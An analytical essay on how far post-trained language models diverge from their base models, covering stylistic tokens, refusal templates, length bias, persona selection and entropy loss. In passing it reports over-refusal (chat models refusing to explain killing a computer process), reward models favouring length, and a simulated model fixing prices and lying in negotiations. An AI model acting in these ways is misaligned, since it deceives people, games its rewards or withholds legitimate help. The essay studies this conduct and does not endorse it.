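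Their word problem shows both parts. The task is to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. With the new final layer, it writes out the steps and gets all three products right, but adds them incorrectly and answers $894. The chat model gives the correct total, $694. The last two answers differ in only one digit. In a count of differing positions, that digit counts no more than "To" in place of a heading, but it determines whether the answer is correct.

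The final layer recovers more than style, however, since writing out the steps helped the base model get all three products right. What the final layer recovers shows how simple a change to the network is, but not whether the change affects the answer.

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) reported even larger effects from a small number of words. They first found that a base model's uncertainty predicts where it and its chat version will disagree. On maths problems, when Llama 2's 70B base model gave its top token less than 10 per cent probability, the chat model chose a different token over 90 per cent of the time. The base model gave its top token less than 50 per cent probability at only 11 per cent of positions, but these included more than 80 per cent of the positions where the two models disagreed.

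They then let a large base model write until the probability of its most likely next token fell below a threshold of 30 or 40 per cent. A much smaller chat model then supplied one word, and the base model carried on. The small model contributed about 10 per cent of the tokens. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the 70B Llama 2 base model scored 33.8 per cent alone and 57.9 per cent with these insertions, compared with 42.5 for the small chat model and 56.7 for the large one. With Google's Gemma 2, the combination reached 70.3 per cent and the large chat model 74.4. In one example, the small model inserts little more than "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", and the base model then works through a subtraction problem that it had previously answered wrongly in one line.

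Fei and colleagues took these results as support for the view that post-training changes a few stylistic tokens. The results show that the large base model already had most of the ability it needed, but words that raise a score from 34 to 58 per cent are not style in the sense used here. Some of the gain may also have come from ending the response at the right point, which the small model controlled. The maths scoring took the last number in the response, so a base model that answered correctly and then kept writing could be marked wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that a few such words also narrow the range of what a base model writes.

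### Other training shifts other words

The shifted words in these studies are conversational partly because the models were trained on conversations. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the position count after SFT on reasoning problems derived from computer programs. They found 78.9 per cent of positions unshifted and 5.5 per cent shifted, almost the same as in the 2023 chat models, but the shifted words were now terms such as "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid". Zhang and colleagues see these as a mixture of task behaviour and the phrasing of the training data. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems shifted only 0.2 per cent of positions. The starting models had already been through post-training, so they probably had a chat style before the comparison began.

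*ADEPT* (2025) applied the count after further pretraining on specialist text and likewise describes the shifted tokens as specialised. A shifted share of around 5 per cent can therefore reflect quite different kinds of change, and telling them apart requires looking at which tokens shifted. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models comes from a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier studies suggested.

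Divergence can also come from lost knowledge, which is neither style nor successful pursuit of the goal. After removing the effect of filler words, Ye and colleagues found that the KL between Llama 3 8B and its fine-tuned versions fell as the number of training questions grew from 60 to 240, then rose again with more. The rise was steepest when the training questions were about facts the base model barely knew. As the KL rose, accuracy fell on facts the base model had known well. With 1,920 training questions, models trained on unfamiliar facts correctly answered 83.5 per cent of questions about these well-known facts, compared with 93.2 per cent for models trained on familiar facts.

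### Refusal openings

Refusals are the clearest case of a template. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". A 7B Gemma chat model began 96.7 per cent of its responses to the same instructions with "I am unable".

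To test whether refusal openings are only style or a means of preventing harmful answers, the researchers also inserted them into the base models' responses and let the models continue. Without an opening, Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, according to an automatic judge. Starting the response with "I apologize" reduced this to 14.4 per cent, "I am unable" to 8.1 per cent, and "I apologize, but I cannot" to 2.1 per cent. For Gemma's base model, the last of these openings reduced harmful answers from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by refusing seldom goes on to help.

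Opening with a refusal is therefore a means to an outcome, while the choice of refusal phrase is mostly style. As a rough illustration, suppose the base model opens with "I apologize, but I cannot" one time in 10,000 (an invented figure), and a policy always opens that way and then continues as the base model would. The policy's KL from the base model is log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If every instruction had the average rate of harmful answers, the fall in that rate from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent would account for 1.0 nat of outcome divergence. The other 8.2 nats would be same-outcome divergence, because the base model already avoided a harmful answer almost a third of the time, usually without this phrase.

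The division changes if the goal is an explicit refusal. A base model can avoid giving harmful help by repeating the question or wandering off the subject, but a developer may not count that as success. If the base model explicitly refused, in any wording, one time in 100, always refusing would account for 4.6 nats and always using the same phrase would account for the other 4.6. Under either definition of the goal, much of the divergence comes from fixed wording, but the template also determines whether the user's request is met.

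### Divergence beyond the opening

Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence at each token and found it much higher in the first few positions than later. They concluded that most of the divergence from safety training is in the opening tokens. They attribute this to training putting little pressure on later tokens. Human-written examples rarely start to comply and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would penalize.

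However, their measurement used harmful answers that another model wrote and that the chat model would almost never produce, whereas the KL defined earlier averages over the policy's own responses. The measurement shows that the chat model stays close to the base model once a harmful answer is under way, but not how the nats are distributed within an ordinary refusal.

The opening's share of the total divergence also depends on the length of the refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts, the KL is about 1.8 nats per token at the start and falls to about 0.5 at later positions. One of the Llama 2 refusals that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. If a refusal of that length had 1.8 nats at each of the first five tokens and 0.5 at each of the rest, the opening would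 contribute 9 nats and the remainder 160. The opening would then make up only about 5 per cent of the total, despite having the highest divergence per token.

The later nats may still come from style. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model continued to favour more than the chat model did, and most were formatting, punctuation and common words, with little openly harmful content. This fits a broad change in writing style, but it is weak evidence about style's share of the divergence, because punctuation and common words are plausible next tokens in almost any text, and a list of frequent tokens does not measure how many nats each contributes.

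More recent safety training can deliberately spread the divergence further into the response. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models, which write out long working before their final answer. It rewarded them for assessing in that working whether a request was harmful, and for giving safe, consistent and useful answers. The KL from the same reasoning model before safety training stayed high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. On one benchmark, the share of a 7B model's responses with safe final answers rose from 71.8 to 98.9 per cent, and the share whose working also met the benchmark's standard rose from 24.6 to 77.9 per cent.

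Outcomes clearly changed, but a template can still account for part of a divergence that lasts throughout the response. Before the reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples that followed a fixed pattern: assess the request, identify the harm, justify the judgement, refuse, and redirect the user. Repeating that pattern in every response would keep the KL high even where a shorter refusal would have been just as safe. Researchers could test how much of the pattern the safe answers depend on by rewording the assessments without changing their conclusions, then letting the model finish the response.

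## Do verbosity and a fixed persona count as goal pursuit if training rewarded them?

A longer response accumulates more KL divergence even if the model's habits stay the same. Selecting one of the characters that a base model can already write adds at most a fixed number of nats, regardless of length. Training often rewards both a wordy style and a particular character, so both could be signs of optimization, but it is less clear whether the training process or the trained model is doing the optimizing.

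### Length multiplies small differences

KL adds up over tokens, so a policy that differs from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats for a 200-token response and 40 nats for an 800-token one. By the best-of-n formula, 10 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 60,000 samples, and 40 nats to choosing the best of about 6 × 10¹⁷. This increase can come from length alone, without the policy becoming more selective at any point in the text.

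Little of the increase in divergence comes from length itself. Suppose the reference reaches 800 tokens in 5 per cent of its responses and the policy always does. That difference contributes log 20, or 3.0 nats, to the policy's divergence. The other 37 of its 40 nats come from how its responses differ from the reference's responses that also reach 800 tokens.

The right unit depends on the question. Nats per token measure how much two models' writing differs at a typical point and allow comparisons between models that write at different lengths. Claims about optimization need nats per response, because best-of-n selection, outcome divergence and Yudkowsky's measure all concern complete responses. For an agent that takes many steps before anyone judges the result, the equivalent unit is the whole episode. Either figure should be reported with the average length. Divergence tends to be highest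 near the start of a response, so padding the end with predictable text lowers the nats per token while slightly raising the total.

Average output on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, according to measurements by the research group Epoch AI cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). If divergence stayed at 0.05 nats per token, two years of growth at the lower rate would raise the total for an average response from 10 nats to 48. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested chat models on prompts for which a short answer is ideal. Excess length did not consistently rise or fall with newer or more capable models, and the paper attributes the excess to post-training rather than scale.

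### How much of the reward was for length?

In the best-known attempt to measure this, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models. They sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared the reward before and after training in each band, so gains within a band could not come from a shift to longer answers. They also ran the same training with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length.

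| Data | Mean tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The technical answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the model had less to gain by writing more. Language models judged the comparisons and may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the conversation data, picking the longest of eight SFT samples gave longer answers than the length-only training (117 tokens against 98) but won only 52 per cent of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training raised the length to 163 tokens and cut the win rate to 51 per cent. Singhal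 and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Rewarding length therefore changed other features of the answers too.

These percentages are shares of the reward gain, not of the KL. Length accounted for 98 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, but most of the KL could still have come from wording unrelated to the reward, as in the 800-token example.

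Reward models have changed since then. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. We therefore cannot assume that a current model is wordy because its reward model favored long answers.

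Human voters still tend to favour longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rival won 67 per cent of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. Arena found in 2024 that length mattered more than any layout feature for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the influence of style was fairly stable between April and July 2025.

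Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from a French public leaderboard. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other features of presentation, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3 per cent higher odds of winning. The figure for bold text was 11 per cent. Adjusting for everything they measured moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking. However, the adjusted ranking agreed no better with outside tests of ability than the original, and Zilinskas and colleagues note that a longer answer may simply be more complete. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers that won comparisons were longer, but that preference was negatively associated with the aspects of quality that matter for safety.

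Training could turn a preference that voters would hardly notice into a strong habit. An 8.3 per cent increase in odds moves an even vote only from 50 to 52 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, the log of the odds that one answer beats another equals the difference in their rewards, which here is log 1.083, or 0.08. The exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies the relative odds of two answers by exp(reward difference / β). With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one rise about sevenfold. This assumes that the reward model reproduces the votes exactly, that length itself causes the advantage and that nobody rescales the reward.

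### Selecting a character has a maximum cost

Base models learn from text by very many kinds of writer, and can continue a document in the voice of any of them. A persona is one such character, with its own manner, opinions and aims. We can treat the base model as a mixture. For a given prompt, it produces a particular character with probability w and anything else with probability 1 − w. Writing p for the distribution of that character's responses and r for the rest,

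π₀(y) = w × p(y) + (1 − w) × r(y).

*R²A* (2026) uses a similar decomposition and notes that it describes a model's behaviour without requiring separate modules inside the network.

The second term cannot be negative, so π₀(y) is at least w × p(y). If post-training selects the character and changes nothing else, the policy π equals p, and for every response

log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] ≤ −log w.

The KL is the average of the left side, so it cannot exceed −log w either. For a character with a prior weight of one in 1,000, the maximum is 6.9 nats, whether the response has 20 tokens or 20,000. The same maximum applies to all of the model's turns in a conversation combined, provided the character stays the same throughout.

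The total stops growing because the writer can soon be identified from the text. Suppose that each token the character writes is twice as probable under p as under r, and that w is one in 1,000. The first ten tokens then contribute 6.2 nats. All later tokens together can add only 0.7, because by then the reference would most likely continue in the same voice too. For the same reason, the text after a stock opening adds little to the total.

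Post-training may also rewrite the character, for instance by giving it a fondness for bold headings that the base model's version lacks. The same inequality then gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ −log w + KL(π ‖ p).

The last term measures how far the policy has moved from how the base model would have written the character, and it can grow with every token.

### Testing whether selection is enough

The bound gives a test for the claim that a large divergence is "just the persona". Selection alone can produce a divergence of D nats only if the character's prior weight w is at most e⁻ᴰ. Selecting a one-in-1,000 character therefore accounts for at most 6.9 nats, which a policy diverging by 0.05 nats per token passes after 138 tokens, so it cannot explain the divergence of longer responses. Explaining 100 nats would require a prior weight below 10⁻⁴³, whereas a character that appeared in only one document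 out of ten billion would have a frequency corresponding to 23 nats. Document frequency is only a rough guide to plausible weights, since a base model can also combine traits that never appeared together in a single document. A combination of ten independent traits, each with a probability of one in ten, would also correspond to 23 nats.

The weight w has to be estimated independently of the measured divergence. Otherwise, anyone could call the policy itself a persona of the base model and set w low enough to fit the divergence, which repeats the mistake of choosing the target after seeing the result. One way to estimate w is to sample from the base model and count how often the character appears, but this works only for fairly common characters. The bound holds for every response as well as on average, so a single response that is e⁴⁰ times as likely under the policy as under the reference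 rules out any weight above e⁻⁴⁰.

Looking at how the divergence accumulates may be easier. If training only selected a character the base model already had, the running total should level off. Giving the base model several of the policy's earlier responses as context should also remove most of the divergence on the next one, because the context has already identified the character. Whatever remains must come from something else, such as a rewritten character or the lower randomness that later training often brings. The illustrative 325-token refusal would clearly fail the first test, because it kept adding 0.5 nats per token to the end. Its total of about 169 nats would require the character to have a prior weight of around 10⁻⁷³.

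A divergence below the limit does not show that persona selection caused it, since a single unusual phrase can cost five nats too.

### What is known about the assistant character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposes that base models learn to simulate many characters and that post-training mainly brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of its evidence comes from how narrow training generalizes. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if the examples make the model more likely to simulate malicious characters. Training on the same code no longer has this broad effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because a helpful character would also write it on request.

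Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside neural networks that control character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns form early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and then remain stable.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in models' internal activity. They instructed three open chat models to play 275 roles, recorded the average activity for each role, and extracted the main directions in which the roles differed. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end of the most important direction. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other end, and the default Assistant was very close to that end. The researchers could also examine a base model for one of the model families, and they found nearly identical directions in it.

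This supports the view that post-training draws on characters the base model already had, but it provides less evidence about w. Lu and colleagues fed the base model responses that the chat model had written. This showed that the base model distinguishes these characters, but it didn't measure how often the base model would produce the Assistant unprompted. Lu and colleagues also describe the Assistant as an amalgam of several archetypes, so its prior weight could be much lower than that of any ordinary consultant or tutor.

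The character is also not firmly fixed. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to it only loosely, because models often drifted from it in conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to persona instructions depends closely on how it was post-trained.

Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of their theory, on which fine-tuning only changes how much weight each existing character gets, and find it too strong. In one of their tests, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between a task the model favours and a harmful one it does not. The model then continues the user's message, where the Assistant is not speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the favoured task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time, while its base model was typically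 close to even. If continuations that named neither side are excluded, the divergence is only about 0.6 nats, but it favours a particular outcome, which verbosity alone does not do. The researchers list several possible explanations, including preferences held by the network as a whole and the Assistant's traits carrying over into other voices.

### Selection in training and selection by the policy

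One objection to setting length and persona aside is that the model has these habits because training rewarded them. Since they result from optimization, perhaps the nats they add to the divergence should count as goal pursuit.

This is right about the training process. Where longer answers scored higher, weight updates made them more likely. If the stated goal is a high score from the reward model, length is a means to it, and the nats needed to reach the higher score count as outcome divergence. People can add further selection. For example, LMArena said in April 2025 that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference (note reproduced in Willison, 2025).

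But the question is whether the trained model strongly pursues a goal. By agency, Marks and colleagues roughly mean that a system prefers some outcomes to others, works out where its actions would lead, and acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Training can instill a habit without producing any of this. A policy may write 800 tokens because training made long answers likely, or because it works out what will score best on each request and concludes that a long answer will. The two policies could agree exactly on the probability of every response to the prompts where KL divergence was measured, so the measurement can't tell them apart. To do that, we need a situation in which long answers no longer score best.

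| Situation | Habit left by training | Policy that selects among results |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has no sign that the payoff has changed | Continues | Continues |
| The policy can see that the habit now fails | Continues, except where training taught a response to such signs | Gives way to whatever works, including methods training never rewarded |
| Training continues with the new payoff | Fades over many updates | Can change as soon as the policy detects the new payoff |

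The middle row is the informative one, but it needs careful interpretation. A model that shortens its answers when a user asks for brevity may only be following instructions, which is another trained habit. Better evidence would be a model that learns from its own attempts that long answers fail, then finds a new way to succeed. The result also depends on which goal we are testing for. A policy that chose answers for their score under its old reward model, and had no reason to think the scoring had changed, would keep writing long answers even if users disliked them.

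Verbosity looks mostly like habit on current evidence. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* found that chat models add unnecessary text even to one-line technical requests and simple factual questions. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people and found stable differences in how much weight people gave to length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, rewarded length less. A policy that chose its answers to win each reader's approval should use such comments to adjust their length. If it is equally wordy with every reader, habit is the simpler explanation, although a policy that sought approval but predicted readers' preferences badly would look similar.

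Refusals are a more striking example. Lambert recalls that in 2023 both a Llama 2 chat model and Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, where "kill" is the ordinary technical term for stopping a program. Refusing prevented no harm. The word alone seems to have triggered the refusal template, although Lambert notes that instructions added at deployment may have contributed.

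*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tests the last row of the table more directly. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length, with four runs at each of three penalty levels. Between no penalty and the largest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they had been before this training, so the penalty caused the shift.

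Lamparth and colleagues call this a redirection of optimization pressure, from length to other features that the reward model also scores highly. The training process did the redirecting, though the result may resemble an agent looking for a new route to its goal after someone has blocked the old one. The runs began from the same model, and 600 steps of updates under different rewards produced different habits. One reason confidence would rise is that hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models give answers lower scores for including them. Dropping a hedge therefore both shortens the answer and avoids the lower score. None of this requires the policy to compare results as it runs.

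The policy could be selecting a persona if the character changes to suit the result. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical system trained to keep users engaged, which might learn a simple routine that switches characters whenever the current one loses the user's interest. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of its characters did. Its manner should be less predictable across different users, and its character should change when engagement drops. A persona that stays the same whether or not it works is no evidence of such a routine.

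Training that selects a character can also select its goals. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. If post-training had selected a ruthless trader with a prior weight of one in 1,000, the total KL divergence would be at most 6.9 nats, less than the 12 nats from the hypothetical stock phrase. The KL would be no larger even if the trader chose each move by its expected profit.

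## How much do lower temperature and lost entropy add?

A policy can diverge from its reference just by giving the reference's more likely responses more often, without any new phrase, layout or character. Sampling software can do this to any model without training it, through a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Post-training often builds a similar effect into the weights, so that a model's responses vary less even at temperature 1.

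### Splitting KL into surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a response under the reference is −log π₀(y), which is high when the reference would rarely write it. Its average over the policy's responses is the cross-entropy. Writing out the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = cross-entropy − H(π),

where H is the entropy. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, use this form to study how a training objective changes a model's entropy. The reference's average surprisal on its own responses is just its entropy, H(π₀). Adding and subtracting that quantity gives

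KL(π ‖ π₀) = [cross-entropy − H(π₀)] + [H(π₀) − H(π)].

The first bracket is the change in surprisal, meaning how much less likely the policy's responses are under the reference model than the reference model's own responses. The second is the entropy lost. The stock phrase from the earlier example adds about 12 nats to the first bracket and barely changes the second.

Sharpening has the opposite pattern. Suppose a policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)^α, with α above 1. As α grows, the average log-probability of the policy's responses under the reference rises at a rate equal to the variance of that log-probability. This variance is positive unless the reference gives all its responses equal probability, which leaves nothing to sharpen. Except in that case, the surprisal falls, so the first bracket is negative and the entropy lost is larger than the KL.

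### Three tokens

A reference model might give three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03 nats. At temperature 0.5, we square the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divide each by their sum, 0.38. The table compares the result with those for a milder temperature and for always taking the top token, which is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

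| Sampling rule | Probabilities | Change in surprisal | Entropy lost | KL | KL over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.519, 0.294, 0.187 | −0.0146 | 0.0154 | 0.0008 | 0.4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | −0.119 | 0.176 | 0.057 | 28.5 |
| Always the top token | 1, 0, 0 | −0.337 | 1.030 | 0.693 | 347 |

The entropy loss is larger than the KL in every row, by a factor of about 19 at temperature 0.9 but only 1.5 for the top-token rule. For a small drop in temperature, the entropy loss grows in proportion to the change in the exponent, while the KL grows with the square of that change. Sharpening that removes only a little variety therefore adds very little KL.

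The last column assumes 500 positions with these same three probabilities, each independent of the others. At temperature 0.5 the total is 28.5 nats. The best-of-n formula gives the same divergence for picking the best of about 6.5 × 10¹² samples. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, and it is practically exact here because even the likeliest 500-token text has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Lowering the temperature produces this divergence by squaring the token probabilities, without scoring any responses or drawing more than one sample.

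Entropy loss can also understate the KL. Suppose a policy assigns the second row's three probabilities in reverse order, with 0.658 on the token that was least likely under the reference. Its entropy loss is still 0.176 nats, but its KL is 0.56 nats, ten times as much as in the second row, because the surprisal has risen by 0.39 nats instead of falling.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains why keeping the original order results in a smaller KL. Temperature scaling is a projection, meaning that among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest in KL to the original. A measured loss of entropy therefore sets a minimum for the KL, equal to that of the reference sharpened to the same entropy, but no maximum.

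### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

A language model can be sharpened in two ways. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, while the power distribution acts on complete responses, giving each a probability proportional to π₀(y)^α. Sampling at temperature 1/α does not produce the power distribution, even though the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves this and calls the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception.

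Temperature rescales probabilities at every token, by a factor that depends on the text so far, while the power distribution rescales them once, over all responses. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two agree only if the product of the per-token factors is the same for every response. This is true of the 500 independent positions above, but not normally of real text.

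*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, a and b, and responses of length two. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, either token is equally likely. With α at 2, responses starting with b have a total probability of 0.213 under the power distribution and 0.308 at the equivalent temperature of 0.5. Under temperature, the first token's probability depends only on the original 0.6 and 0.4. Under the power distribution, it also depends on the second token, which is uncertain after b, so no single response starting with b can become very likely. The power distribution's KL from the reference is 0.131 nats, about twice the 0.064 nats for temperature, so the same exponent can produce quite different KLs.

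*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the power distribution favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated. It can even change which first token is most likely, which temperature can't do. Suppose token a has probability 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while token b has probability 0.6 and three equally likely ones. Each response starting with b then has probability 0.2. Squaring the response probabilities gives 0.16 for the response starting with a and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 in total for those starting with b, so a becomes the more likely first token.

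The argument that sharpening lowers surprisal always holds for the power distribution. For temperature, it holds at each position, but total surprisal can still rise because changing early tokens changes which later contexts the model reaches. If the more likely first token leads to a very open-ended continuation, lowering the temperature makes that continuation more frequent, and responses may become more varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* gives a toy example in which raising the temperature lowers the entropy.

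Sharpening can also come from the training objective. The usual KL penalty charges the policy for cross-entropy and credits it for entropy at the same rate, β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two terms separate weights:

average reward + a × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

The best policy under this objective is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/a) × exp(reward / a). When a equals β, this is the familiar solution, and if every response earns the same reward, the policy stays at the reference. When a is smaller than β, equal rewards instead produce the reference distribution raised to a power above 1 and renormalized, so the policy diverges from the reference even though no response is better than any other. Slocum and colleagues mostly set a above β, giving entropy more weight to restore variety.

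### Is post-training a form of sharpening?

If post-training only sharpened the base model, the base model should assign high probability to the trained model's responses. It often does when the training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers can be checked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) drew 16 responses to each of two competition problems from a 7-billion-parameter base model and from a version trained with RLVR, then computed the base model's perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that the perplexity of responses falls further as RLVR continues.

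Karan and Du found the same pattern on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model's responses were concentrated at the highest likelihoods under the base model, more heavily than responses sampled from an approximate power distribution with α = 4. However, they averaged the likelihoods over tokens, while KL depends on the total for each response. The trained model's responses were also longer, averaging 671 tokens compared with 600 for the base model, so total surprisal would have fallen only if surprisal per token dropped by more than about 11 per cent.

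Sharpening is a poor explanation for some correct responses, because it makes unlikely responses rarer still. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a different objective, and the model solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained version had solved. Fifteen correct responses to those problems had very high perplexity under the base model, far above that of the base model's own wrong answers. The problems were picked because the base model fails on them, so these responses can't be used to estimate average surprisal.

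Changing the temperature does not change how a model ranks the tokens at any position, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot change which token comes first. In Lin and colleagues' comparison for Llama 2, about 22 per cent of the chat model's tokens were not the base model's top-ranked token, and lower temperature alone cannot account for these.

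Training meant only to lower the temperature can still change the ranking of tokens. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models generate responses at reduced temperature and then trained them on those responses, right or wrong, with no reward. If a network could fit every position separately, repeating this would be equivalent to lowering the temperature. In their test, the most likely token changed at 7 of 240 positions. Li and colleagues attribute such changes to shared weights, since fitting one response also alters predictions elsewhere.

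Lowering the per-token temperature cannot change which token is most likely, but sharpening the distribution over whole responses can, as in the example with a and b. Comparing the probabilities of complete responses would test for this kind of sharpening. Under a power distribution, the policy's log-probability for a response is α times the reference's plus a constant, so plotting one against the other should give a straight line. If training had added a stock greeting, some points would fall well off that line.

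### How much entropy does post-training remove?

*LLM Probability Concentration* by Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) has the most extensive measurements. It uses the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy. A model that is always certain has a branching factor of 1, and the three-token reference above has a branching factor of 2.8.

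Yang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt from base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories and continuations of random strings. The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in the chat models. At the start of a response, it could be ten times lower, at about 1.2 instead of 12. Post-training had a much larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

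A two- to fivefold fall in branching factor is a loss of 0.7 to 1.6 nats of entropy per token, or roughly 350 to 800 nats over 500 tokens. This loss is only the second bracket of the split, and would equal the KL only if the base model assigned the chat model's text the same average log-probability as its own. The split uses the entropy of whole responses, so length also matters. If the branching factor falls from 4 to 2, the entropy per token is halved, and a chat model that writes twice as much has the same total entropy as the base model.

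The branching factor usually falls over the course of a response in both base and chat models. It falls even when the prompt is a random string, so post-training does not cause this part of the decline. As a check, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, and the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again as the model continued. Post-training lowers the overall level and makes the early part of the fall steeper.

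*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) suggests that this is more than a uniform drop in temperature. It found that RLHF models put nearly all their next-token probability on one token when continuing their own text, but were about as uncertain as base models, or slightly more so, on text written by people. A uniformly lower temperature would have reduced their uncertainty on both kinds of text, so at least some of the lost entropy must come from the kind of text the models write.

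### A few words can remove a lot of entropy

Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training steers a model towards stylistic words such as "Sure", and that the base model would also be predictable after those words. They tested this with the nudging method of Fei and colleagues, using Llama 3's 8B chat model to supply occasional words to the 70B base model, mostly early in the response. The base model's branching factor fell quickly on general instructions and more slowly, though still substantially, on multiple-choice questions.

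The test shows that a few words are enough to lead a base model into low-entropy continuations. It is harder to say how much of the fall in branching factor is due to assistant style specifically, because the branching factor declines with position anyway and another model makes the base model's most uncertain choices. Inserting equally confident words from a different kind of writer at the same points would help separate these effects.

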